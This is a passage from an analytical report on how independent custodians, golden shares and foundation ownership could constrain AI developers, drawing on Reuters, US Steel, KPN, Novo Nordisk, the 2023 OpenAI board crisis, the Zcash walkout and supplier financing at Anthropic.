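Binding powers are also of little use if the company can change who sits on the board, so the legal structure matters at least as much as the voting rules. The choice of members matters too, because an outside expert may have a stake in a competitor. Elon Musk had one soon after he attended a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board.

Suppose Ashby owned no monitor and had only a contract to review Dunmore's launches. The contract should require Dunmore to seek a new review whenever it widens a product's use, because Axon's board had examined a small pilot and then read about plans for drones in schools. Dunmore should pay several years' fees into a trust in advance, as Meta does. Ashby would need the right to sue in its own name to enforce every power it holds. The contract should also bar Dunmore from changing the eligibility rules for reviewers, and name an outside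 body to fill the seats if they all fall vacant.

Few companies would volunteer for those terms. Unilever accepted an independent board because it wanted to buy Ben & Jerry's, and its lawyers designed the structure to make the bid stand out, according to the directors' memorandum. An AI developer is most likely to agree to a strong contract when it needs something in return, such as a regulator's approval or a large customer's business.

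## Golden shares and foundation-owned companies outside AI

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a veto under a contract they could barely enforce. A golden share puts the veto in the company's charter instead and attaches it to a share with a named holder.

Some golden shares carry consent rights, so the company needs the holder's approval before it takes specified steps, such as closing a factory. Others have no votes until a specified event occurs, and then have enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Suppose Ashby holds a golden share in Dunmore that gains its votes when any investor passes 15 percent. If a careless buyer collects 40 million of Dunmore's 100 million shares, Ashby can outvote the buyer at every shareholder meeting. Anthropic's Class T share is similar to these golden shares, but it gives its holder the right to elect directors, not to veto decisions.

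### The Reuters Founders Share

In 1941 the Press Association, which owned the news agency Reuters, wanted to sell half of it to newspaper proprietors. The war had brought censorship and propaganda, so the shareholders agreed on principles to protect the agency, including that no single interest, group or faction should come to dominate it. When Reuters listed on the stock market in 1984, anyone could buy shares, so the owners created a separate company, run by trustees, and gave it one Founders Share to uphold that principle. According to that company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), the trustees could limit any shareholder to 15 percent and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution. An investor who exceeded the limit would lose the votes on the holding until Reuters' board had sold the excess.

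The best account of the share being used is second-hand. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who then chaired the trustees, gave it in *Principles and power*, a 2014 interview in The Baron. His predecessor, Pehr Gyllenhammar, had told him that the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch, a Reuters director, exceeded the 15 percent limit around the time of the flotation. The trustees suggested that he sell, and warned that they would otherwise sell the shares for him, perhaps at a worse price. Murdoch sold. Having a numerical limit helped because nobody had to prove that he would slant the news.

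The trustees faced a much harder decision in 2007, when the Canadian information group Thomson offered $17.2 billion for Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 percent of the combined business, which would amount to control by one interest. The two companies made the trustees' support a condition that neither could waive (Thomson Reuters, *Thomson and Reuters in discussions to form global leader*, 2007). Press Gazette quoted a letter expressing "deep concerns" about whether Reuters would keep its standards and independence.

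The trustees agreed to let Woodbridge exceed the 15 percent limit for as long as the Thomson family controls it. In return, Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles and not to pass its shares to anyone who had not accepted the principles, unless the trustees agreed. If its stake falls to 35 percent or below, the trustees regain their old rights over it. On a call about the deal, a speaker claimed the new protections were more precise and sustainable than the old ones (Thomson Reuters).

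The trustees seem to have allowed the takeover for financial reasons. Ellemann-Jensen recalled that his first trustees' meeting was held among French Impressionist paintings at the Fleet Street headquarters. The paintings were gone by the second meeting, and the building by the third. Another of the principles requires Reuters to have the resources to stay a leading news business, and he argued that it could no longer do so alone. His interviewer asked whether the takeover had shown that the trustees were powerless. After a long pause he answered, "You've got a point there, of course." But he insisted that they could have refused, and that Reuters would then have kept declining.

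He was probably right on both counts. The trustees had a real veto, but using it would not have raised any money, and they would have had to live with the consequences. Ashby would be in the same position if Dunmore were close to bankruptcy and its only buyer had a poor safety record.

Woodbridge now owns about 70 percent of Thomson Reuters, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If any other investor acquires 15 percent of the votes or tries to control 30 percent, the trustees can still use the Founders Share to cast enough votes, alone or with approved shareholders, to defeat that investor. The company also needs the trustees' consent to sell the news agency or change the rights of the Founders Share, so a majority of shareholders cannot remove the trustees' powers on its own.

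The trustees gained more power over the news business in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold 55 percent of its financial data business to funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone. The trustees supported the sale, and the company gave them additional protections, including a right to approve any material future deal involving the news business. The data business also agreed to take Reuters news for 30 years, which gave the agency a long-term income.

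Trustees are chosen with unusual care. A nomination committee proposes them, and its members include two people appointed in consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of British and Australian press associations, and one person from the Thomson Reuters board. Trustees serve three-year terms, for at most nine years in total. Outsiders therefore have a say in who becomes a trustee, which the drafters at Ben & Jerry's never arranged. But the trustees only have to meet twice a year, and Ellemann-Jensen said they were no ombudsman for a company of 60,000 people, so they could easily miss a biased story even though they are well placed to notice a takeover.

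### The US government's share in US Steel

The US government acquired its first golden share in June 2025, when President Donald Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion. His predecessor, Joe Biden, had blocked the deal on national security grounds. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion, and the government received one share of Class G stock (G for gold). According to the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell the share and gets no economic benefit from it.

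US Steel's charter requires written consent for certain steps, including changing the company's name, moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cutting the promised investment, closing plants before certain dates and buying competing American businesses. Any such step taken without consent is void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. This is a stronger remedy than damages because banks and buyers that deal with US Steel have their own reason to check that the government has agreed. The government also appoints one director (Spotlight PA (2025)).

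Unusually, U.S. Steel's charter requires consent from Trump personally while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards. A White House official told the broadcaster CNBC instead that later presidents could exercise the veto themselves or choose someone to do it (Newsio (2025)). Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, wrote that he held the share. He delegated the vetoes to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director. Both men keep these roles only while they work for the government, and Trump can replace them sooner.

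#### Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the sale, US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called US Steel's chief executive and told him that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Fortune (2025). The company reversed its decision within days.

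*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, counts this as an exercise of the veto. In a statement printed by Transport Topics (2025), the White House described it as intervention "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", which would mean that threatening a veto by telephone was enough.

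The golden share itself may not have saved the plant. The terms of the sale already required Nippon Steel to keep Granite City operating until 2027, and the steelworkers' union said closing it would violate those terms (CBT News). The government might have enforced that promise without a golden share, though that would probably have taken longer than a few days. The veto also did not make the plant worth running, and Nippon Steel bears the cost of keeping it open.

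#### Flexibility and its price

The Harvard comment welcomes the golden share as a new device. The usual national security agreement sets fixed rules, whereas a golden share lets the company argue that a particular closure or acquisition would do no harm, and lets the government agree. The companies also accepted the share voluntarily, to get a deal they wanted. Even so, the comment predicts that golden shares will rarely be the right answer. Some foreign purchases are too dangerous for any veto to make safe, and when a purchase is harmless, the buyer may withdraw if it has to accept the government as a partner.

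This flexibility is a problem because a politician holds it. The president decides what threatens national security when approving a foreign purchase, and courts cannot review that finding. An elected official also has his own interest in which steel plants stay open. In September 2026 US Steel was negotiating a new contract with the United Steelworkers, and Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) described the national security agreement as a complication for both US Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share had put Trump in a difficult position. A company that cannot freely close plants has less leverage over its union, and the person who holds the veto gets part of the blame for the outcome.

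A government with a golden share in an AI developer could block a sale to a hostile country. It could also use the same consent right to protect jobs in a particular state or to punish a company that had criticised the president, and outsiders might struggle to tell these uses apart.

### Dutch foundations that block takeovers

Some Dutch companies keep a similar defence in reserve. A foundation holds an option to buy a very large number of voting shares, instead of holding a permanent veto.

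1. The company gives an independent foundation the option, which has no effect on ordinary shareholder votes.
2. If a hostile buyer appears, the foundation uses the option, and the company issues new preference shares to it.
3. The foundation pays only a quarter of the shares' nominal value, the small face value printed in the company's accounts, and receives close to half of all votes.
4. When the danger has passed, the company cancels the shares and returns the money.

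The telecoms company KPN used this defence in 2013. América Móvil, the Mexican group controlled by Carlos Slim, held just under 30 percent of KPN and announced on 9 August, without first consulting KPN, that it would bid for the rest. On 29 August the foundation exercised its option and received about 4.26 billion preference shares (Foundation Preference Shares B KPN (2013)). This gave it half the votes minus one, according to Telecompaper's *KPN foundation blocks America Movil bid* (2013). América Móvil still held the same number of shares, but its share of the vote fell to roughly 15 percent.

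Reuters journalist Blenkinsop reported that the foundation paid only €255 million for its half of the votes in KPN, a company worth €10 billion, and that Dutch courts had long accepted the method. América Móvil gave up its takeover attempt in October 2013, complaining that the foundation had made it "impossible" (Connectivity Business). In November the foundation asked KPN to cancel the shares, and shareholders approved this in January 2014. The foundation kept the right to act again (Telecompaper's *KPN foundation to give up controlling stake* (2013)).

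KPN's foundation said that it was protecting shareholders, employees, unions, customers and Dutch society. It also protected KPN's managers from a new owner, and KPN had granted it the option. A foundation of this kind protects the company from outsiders, but it has no comparable power to protect them from the company unless the option has a different trigger.

Dunmore could give Ashby an option to buy shares carrying half its votes, minus one, which Ashby could use if investors tried to cancel its safety powers. Ashby would not need a large stake otherwise, so it would have no profits to protect, but it would need enough cash, or a bank's promise to lend it, to pay for the shares at short notice. Even after buying them, Ashby could not defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

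### Novo Nordisk

Owning a company gives a foundation much more than a veto. Foundations control many large businesses in Denmark, and the best known is the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Like the nonprofit that controls UL Solutions, the Novo Nordisk Foundation keeps control of a listed company through shares with extra votes. The foundation owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which holds all of these shares, known as A shares.

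| Novo Nordisk shares | Part of the capital | Votes per share | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shares, all held by Novo Holdings | About 24 percent | 10 for every vote on a B share | About 76 percent |
| B shares, traded on the stock market | About 76 percent | 1 | About 24 percent |

Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, which bring its total to about 28 percent of the capital and 77 percent of the votes. Other investors put up most of the capital but could not outvote it even if they all agreed. The foundation's statutes bar it from selling the A shares, so it can't accept a buyer's offer for them, however high.

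In 2025 the foundation used this control to replace most of the board. Sales of the weight-loss drug Wegovy had disappointed, and the company had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to revive them (Deccan Herald). The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep the rest, but the foundation wanted broader changes. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two had failed to agree. The board gave way, citing the foundation's majority of the votes in a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

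The chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors left Novo Nordisk's board at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November. The chief executive of Novo Holdings and four employee-elected directors stayed. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and chaired both the foundation and Novo Holdings when they nominated him. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings and told investors he would stay for two to three years. He also said this was not the kind of governance "that we want for the future" (BioSpace).

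The episode took 24 days from the announcement to the vote. Ashby would have few faster ways to change Dunmore's course, but the foundation moved quickly at Novo Nordisk for commercial reasons. It did not abuse its position by doing so, because its statutes require it to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business and research, as well as to support science and humanitarian work, and its grants depend on the companies' profits. The same 77 percent of votes would let it remove directors who had ignored a dangerous side effect, or directors who had delayed a profitable drug to investigate one. How it uses those votes depends on its purpose and on the people who run it.

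### Research on foundation-owned companies

Economists once had good reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. A foundation's board members don't get rich if the company prospers, no outsider can buy the company to replace lazy managers, and most foundation boards choose their own successors. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his co-authors have spent three decades testing this prediction, mostly in Denmark.

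Studies have generally found foundation-owned companies to be about as profitable as others. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) found that they did about as well as family-owned and widely held companies among Denmark's 300 largest businesses between 1982 and 1992. Thomsen and Rose (2004) reached a similar result for companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*. In Germany, Herrmann and Franke (2002) found that foundation-owned firms did, if anything, slightly better than other corporations.

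Foundation-owned companies differ most clearly from other companies in their time horizons. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), compares Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that have other kinds of owners. The foundations keep their companies for longer than other owners do, and the companies replace their managers less often, borrow less, survive longer and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

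Some of these results have more than one possible explanation. Managers may keep their jobs longer because owners are patient or because owners are inattentive. Where a foundation's statutes forbid a sale, companies survive longer partly because they can't be acquired, which is how many other companies disappear.

A bigger problem is selection, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Suppose 100 companies start up, 80 fail within 20 years, and the founders of five survivors then set up foundations. All five companies survived those 20 years, but the foundations had nothing to do with it. Researchers can remove part of this bias by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. But companies aren't assigned to foundations at random. Founders who would rather endow a foundation than sell may have run more cautious businesses all along, and researchers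 can't easily adjust for that.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) compared 121 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for instance by whether the same people ran both. Companies with more distance from their foundation earned a higher return on assets. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes a foundation's board behave more like an ordinary owner, who judges the managers by their results.

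That is modest evidence against the overlapping boards at OpenAI. Poor results may also lead to low distance, since a foundation may move closer when its company is in difficulty. At Novo Nordisk in 2025, which would count as a case of low distance and poor results, the disappointing sales came before the foundation moved closer.

These studies measure profits, debt, survival and management turnover, but not safety. A cigarette maker could do well on all four measures. An owner who thinks in decades may avoid disasters that would ruin the company, but has no such reason to prevent harm to strangers that never leads to a lawsuit or a lost customer.

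### What an AI company could copy

AI companies can easily adopt the split between votes and capital, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both used versions of it. The rule that protects the Founders Share would also be easy to adopt. It prevents shareholders from changing the trustees' rights without the trustees' consent. Anthropic deliberately chose a weaker rule for its trust.

AI developers differ from foundation-owned companies in other industries mainly in how much outside money they need. A profitable drug company can pay for much of its research from sales, so its foundation seldom has to ask investors for help. An AI developer may need tens of billions of dollars before a model brings in any revenue, and each new investor or supplier can ask for a change in the custodian's powers. The Reuters trustees had a firm veto and a good record of using it, but they still made an exception when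 the company needed a richer owner. Keeping debt low is one of the habits that may help Danish companies survive, but it is hard for an AI developer to do while buying computing power years in advance.

Novo Nordisk's foundation can also rely on medicines regulators, which decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell and can demand years of trials first. This lets the foundation concentrate on choosing a competent board. An AI custodian lacks that help. Ashby would itself have to judge the danger of a product that changes every few months, often with tests that Dunmore's own staff had designed.

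Golden shares have worked best where the trigger is easy to see, such as the size of Murdoch's shareholding or a halt in production at a steel plant. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents are a sale of the business, a transfer of model weights to another company, or an attempt to abolish the custodian. A veto over "dangerous" releases would require a judgement about each release, much as if the Reuters trustees had to rule on every news story.

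The older custodians also had time to act. KPN's foundation acted 20 days after the bid, and US Steel announced its plans for Granite City about two months ahead. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after its published safety judgment. If Ashby held a golden share over Dunmore's launches, the charter would have to give Ashby the test results and a fixed period to study them, perhaps 30 days, and make any earlier launch a breach. Declaring the launch void, as US Steel's charter would, would do little once customers have the model.

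## Pressure from staff, investors and suppliers

A custodian with a firm veto and plenty of time may still be unable to use its power, because much of what makes an AI company valuable can leave. Researchers can resign, investors can refuse the next round of funding, and suppliers can sell their computing capacity to someone else. A court can enforce the custodian's rights over the company, but it can't force researchers, investors or suppliers to stay.

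Suppose Ashby can veto Dunmore's March launch, and launching with the faulty monitor would cause an expected $30 million of harm. If Ashby uses the veto and Dunmore's researchers stay, Dunmore repairs the monitor and avoids the harm. But the researchers might instead move to a rival that has no custodian and release a similar model there with no monitor, causing an expected $90 million of harm. The veto reduces expected harm only if the chance of a walkout is below one in three (30 divided by 90). With these invented figures, Ashby has a reason to give in to a believable threat of a walkout even if it cares nothing about Dunmore's profits.

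### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much legal power in 2023 as a custodian can have. Its directors chose their own successors and fully controlled the company that built the models. They appear to have had no duty except to the nonprofit's mission, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Microsoft held 49 percent of the company's equity but could not remove a director. OpenAI had told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

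The board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was chair and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside the company.

On Friday 17 November, all the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

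By Saturday, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were campaigning for Altman's return. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many employees therefore stood to lose a large payout within weeks. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission".

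On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, and Fried and Reiter count 700 from 770, both above 90 percent. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

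Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and he and Brockman were back in their jobs on Wednesday. D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed. Bret Taylor, whom the staff letter had proposed, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board. Altman regained his own board seat in March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it later gave up.

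Microsoft's offer of a job to everyone made the letter much more powerful. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps valuable equity, and the company can usually find a replacement. Here, each signatory risked much less, and the company could not replace them all. Nobody knows how many would have left, since signing a letter is easier than changing employers, and the directors had to decide under the same uncertainty.

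Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal right to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called that a governance failure. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026, he pointed out that the outgoing board had rehired him and appointed its own successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. So the directors kept their legal powers and used them to reverse their own decision.

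### Was safety the reason?

The sequence of events is well established, but people still dispute why the board acted. The new directors commissioned a review, and Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI (2023)). According to OpenAI, the lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary but not the report.

Taylor told reporters that a breakdown of trust had caused Altman's dismissal, and that the old board's concerns were not about product safety or security, finances or statements to customers (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024)). The review found that the directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal (Best of AI's *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*).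 *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the review also found the directors had not realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and outsiders can't check the review's summary against the evidence.

Testimony at the 2026 trial mostly supports the account of a breakdown in trust. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour (Newsday). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the directors a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (RTÉ). Altman denied trying to deceive the board, but there was also testimony that he resisted its oversight (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

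Fried and Reiter, drawing on press reports, think that concern about releasing products too quickly was at least part of the motive. They cite a report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Their view can be reconciled with Taylor's account, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about dangers. A board that does not believe him cannot supervise safety well, even if no particular model has alarmed it.

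The crisis is therefore a poor test of whether staff would revolt over a safety delay. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive without giving detailed reasons and put a large payout at risk, which is very different from asking employees to spend six weeks repairing a product. Employees may have signed the letter for the money, out of loyalty or because, as they wrote in it, they thought the directors were incompetent. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, which suggests that many would have needed strong evidence before accepting a long delay.

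Microsoft's role is also disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return and testified that he had wanted clarity from the board while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Musk's lawyer called Nadella "instrumental" in the reinstatement. The job offers gave employees an alternative employer, whatever Nadella intended.

### The Zcash walkout

Staff did leave another nonprofit-owned technology company, the Electric Coin Company (ECC), in January 2026. ECC employed many of the developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. In 2020 ECC's owners donated their shares to a new charity called Bootstrap, according to We Are All Zashi's *Understanding the Situation*, which presents the views of Bootstrap's independent directors.

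In late 2025 ECC's chief executive, Josh Swihart, worked with outside investors on a plan to move its digital wallet, Zashi, into a private company he would run. The independent directors saw great advantages in new ownership. But charity law requires a careful process when a charity sells property to insiders, because the insiders might pay too little.

We Are All Zashi's *Deal Timeline* (2026) gives the directors' side of the negotiations. They received the first formal documents on 3 December, were given a valuation that covered only some of the assets, and then faced a deadline of 1 January. They say a director who supported the deal warned them on 13 December that if they refused it, Swihart would "fork" the project (copy its open-source code and develop it separately) and take all the employees. The deal's promoter allegedly made a similar threat ten days later.

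The directors let the deadline pass. On 7 January ECC's entire staff resigned (The Block, *Zcash developers quit, form new company after board clash*, 2026). Swihart said the board had "constructively discharged" them, meaning it had changed their terms of employment so much that they could not do their jobs properly. The currency fell by as much as 20 percent (Jaupi, *Zcash Plunges 20% After Entire Core Team Exits Amid Dispute*). By March the team's new company, ZODL, had raised more than $25 million (The Defiant, *Zcash Dev Team's New Company Raises $25M in Seed Round*).

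The two sides later settled. In *A message from the Bootstrap board*, the directors announced that they had authorised the transfer of the wallet and its intellectual property, and that ECC would wind down. The directors kept their seats, but the charity no longer had a development company. The announcement gives no price, so outsiders can't tell whether the charity received fair value.

Zcash is a good second example of staff leaving a nonprofit owner and taking the business with them. In one respect it is stronger evidence than OpenAI, because the employees actually left instead of only threatening to. But it shows much less about safeguards, since the directors favoured a sale in principle and objected to how it was being done, and no dangerous product was involved. If Swihart's account is right, the board did more to cause the departures than it admits. The two sides also disagreed about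 whether the independent directors' terms had expired.

The Zcash developers could also leave unusually easily, because anyone may copy open-source code. OpenAI's researchers could not have taken its models with them. They would have needed either Microsoft's existing licence and computers or many months to train a replacement. A custodian that keeps weights and training methods secure therefore has some protection against a walkout, provided no partner already has a copy.

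### Deals that go around the custodian

A buyer can also obtain a company's staff and technology by agreement, without buying the company.

1. The buyer pays for a non-exclusive licence to the technology.
2. It hires the founders and the researchers it wants.
3. The company gives up any legal claims over the hiring and can use the licence fee to repay its investors.
4. The company keeps its charter, its board and any custodian, but has lost many of the people who made it valuable.

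In March 2024, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. It also hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for the licence. Britain's competition authority later decided that the arrangement counted as a merger, but allowed it.

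Microsoft did not override anyone, because Inflection's leaders wanted the deal and no independent custodian had a veto over it. But the deal shows a limit of the public benefit form, because the directors' balancing duty no longer covered the researchers' work once they moved to Microsoft, a conventional company.

Larger companies have since made several similar deals.

| Date | Buyer | Company | What the buyer obtained |
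|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf, which made coding tools | A licence, the chief executive and some researchers, for a reported $2.4 billion |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq, which designs AI chips | A licence, the chief executive and other leaders, for a reported $20 billion |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | Hume AI, which makes voice technology | A licence, the chief executive and several engineers, for an undisclosed sum |

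None of these companies is known to have had a custodian with power to block the deal. The deals show that the method is quick and that buyers will pay billions to use it, but not how a custodian would respond.

The OpenAI Foundation must approve sales of material assets, but lawyers could argue about whether a non-exclusive licence is a sale. Anthropic's trust would have fewer means of blocking a licence. Fried and Reiter found that, before the listing, it received only five days' notice of certain major transactions. The trustees could still ask their directors to vote against a licence, but they would have to explain the problem and win four votes within those five days.

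A better clause would cover the licence and the hiring together. For example, Dunmore's charter could require Ashby's consent for any licence to its model weights if the buyer also hires more than a tenth of the research staff within a year. Ashby could then stop the licence, but not the hiring. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's employees lose their special voting stock if they join a rival, according to Rijo. Since that stock pays nothing, losing it would deter few people from accepting a much higher salary.

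### Suppliers who own shares

Anthropic's 2026 filings show that a company can deny its suppliers votes and still depend on them. Zinner reports that seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All the shares they bought were non-voting Class N stock.

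| Supplier | Shares in Anthropic | Financing and its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 percent after the listing | Funding tied to computing capacity |
| Google | 13.4 percent after the listing | Up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions |
| AMD | Bought $2.5 billion at the listing | Up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and deploys its chips |
| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion at the listing | Up to $42 billion of notes that stand in for rent on equipment |

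In the exhibits to the October filing, Rijo also found a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake. It is unclear how the cap fits with the 14.6 percent in the final prospectus, but the two figures may count different shares. A cap limits how much of the profit one supplier can claim, but it matters less for control when the shares have no general votes.

The conditions on financing could affect safety decisions more than the shares do. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, though the targets are withheld from the published contract. Suppose a chip supplier has promised Dunmore $500 million if its revenue for the first half of the year reaches $200 million, and Dunmore expects $215 million. Delaying a launch by six weeks would cut revenue by $30 million, to $185 million. Dunmore would then miss the target, which would hold up the $500 million even if the supplier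 had no vote and no opinion about the launch.

AMD's milestones put less pressure on launch dates, because Anthropic can meet them by installing chips and using them for research. Broadcom's terms matter most if something goes wrong. The notes Anthropic issues under them normally carry 9 percent annual interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13 percent. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. After a year, $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.09 billion at the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one.

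Suppliers also profit when Anthropic's valuation rises. Fortune reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. A delay that unsettled investors could therefore hurt Amazon's results as well as its sales of computing power.

This does not show that any supplier has pressed Anthropic to launch a model. Zinner notes that having contractual rights differs from using them. The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on conditional money, at least for a time. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion in cash that Anthropic would otherwise have had to wait for, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from all the share sales, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it will need far more money from customers, lenders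 or investors.

A custodian could ask for a clause in supply and financing contracts that moves every revenue deadline back by the length of any delay it orders for safety reasons. The supplier would wait longer but keep its conditions. The supplier might reasonably ask for a limit on these extensions, since the company could otherwise label any missed target a safety delay.

### Too much power or too little

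Most critics expect custodians to do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review that Fried and Reiter discuss, treats employees paid in equity as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission. It concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that nonprofit-controlled AI laboratories must compete with ordinary companies for money and engineers, and may have to become more like them to succeed.

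OpenAI's history supports much of this argument. It began as a nonprofit, created a company with capped profits in 2019 to accept Microsoft's money, and removed the cap in 2025. According to Fried and Reiter, it removed the cap partly because the investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on the change. But the drift went less far than OpenAI had proposed, because the attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Danish foundation-owned companies are also evidence that such drift isn't inevitable, though they rarely need outside money on this scale.

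Fried and Reiter think critics have overlooked the opposite danger. They use the term "mission guardians" for trustees and directors who choose their own successors and can override investors, and describe them as agents without principals. Nobody can dismiss these guardians for bad judgment or reward them with a bonus for serving humanity well. They may therefore harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

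Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. After its independent directors decided to end sales in the West Bank, its parent company, Unilever, faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. At OpenAI, the board put investors' money at risk by firing Altman in 2023, but he returned. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies.

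These cases show that a custodian can make things worse, but not that it had too much power. Unilever decided on the permanent licence, and the directors' contract was too weak to stop it. OpenAI's directors failed because they could not keep the staff. A different board might have prepared a successor, explained its evidence and spoken to investors before acting. Sutskever and Murati left months after the crisis, so it may not have been their main reason for leaving.

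The sample is also tiny, as Fried and Reiter identify only three companies whose guardians had missions sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that they do not know whether OpenAI's strong guardians are good for society. Fried has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

They conclude that investors should prefer a "kill switch", their term for an override like the one over Anthropic's trust. They expect shareholders to use it only against guardians who behave unreasonably, but accept that it weakens the guardians' ability to protect the public. Their analysis predates the listing, which may have left the founders with far more influence over any override than the investors it was meant to protect.

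Custodians who never win a public fight can still be useful, because a veto can change plans before a conflict begins. If Dunmore's executives know that Ashby will refuse a monitor that misses requests spread over several conversations, they have a reason to test for that fault in December. Ashby then never has to use its veto, and the staff have nothing to protest about. Fried and Reiter similarly predict that fear of the override will restrain Anthropic's directors without anyone using it.

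Ben & Jerry's gives this reply some support, since its board and Unilever settled their differences in private for about two decades. The reply also fits Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee delayed models by asking for more information and met no resistance. The effect is probably strongest for modest requests made early. A six-week repair hurts employees far less than losing their chief executive, so few would resign over it.

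But the custodian also adjusts its plans to the reaction it expects. If Ashby fears that Dunmore's researchers will leave, it may ask for two weeks for a repair that needs six. Dunmore would agree, and outsiders would see the company accept every request without knowing that the custodian had asked for too little time.

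## Who can enforce the arrangement and who can change it

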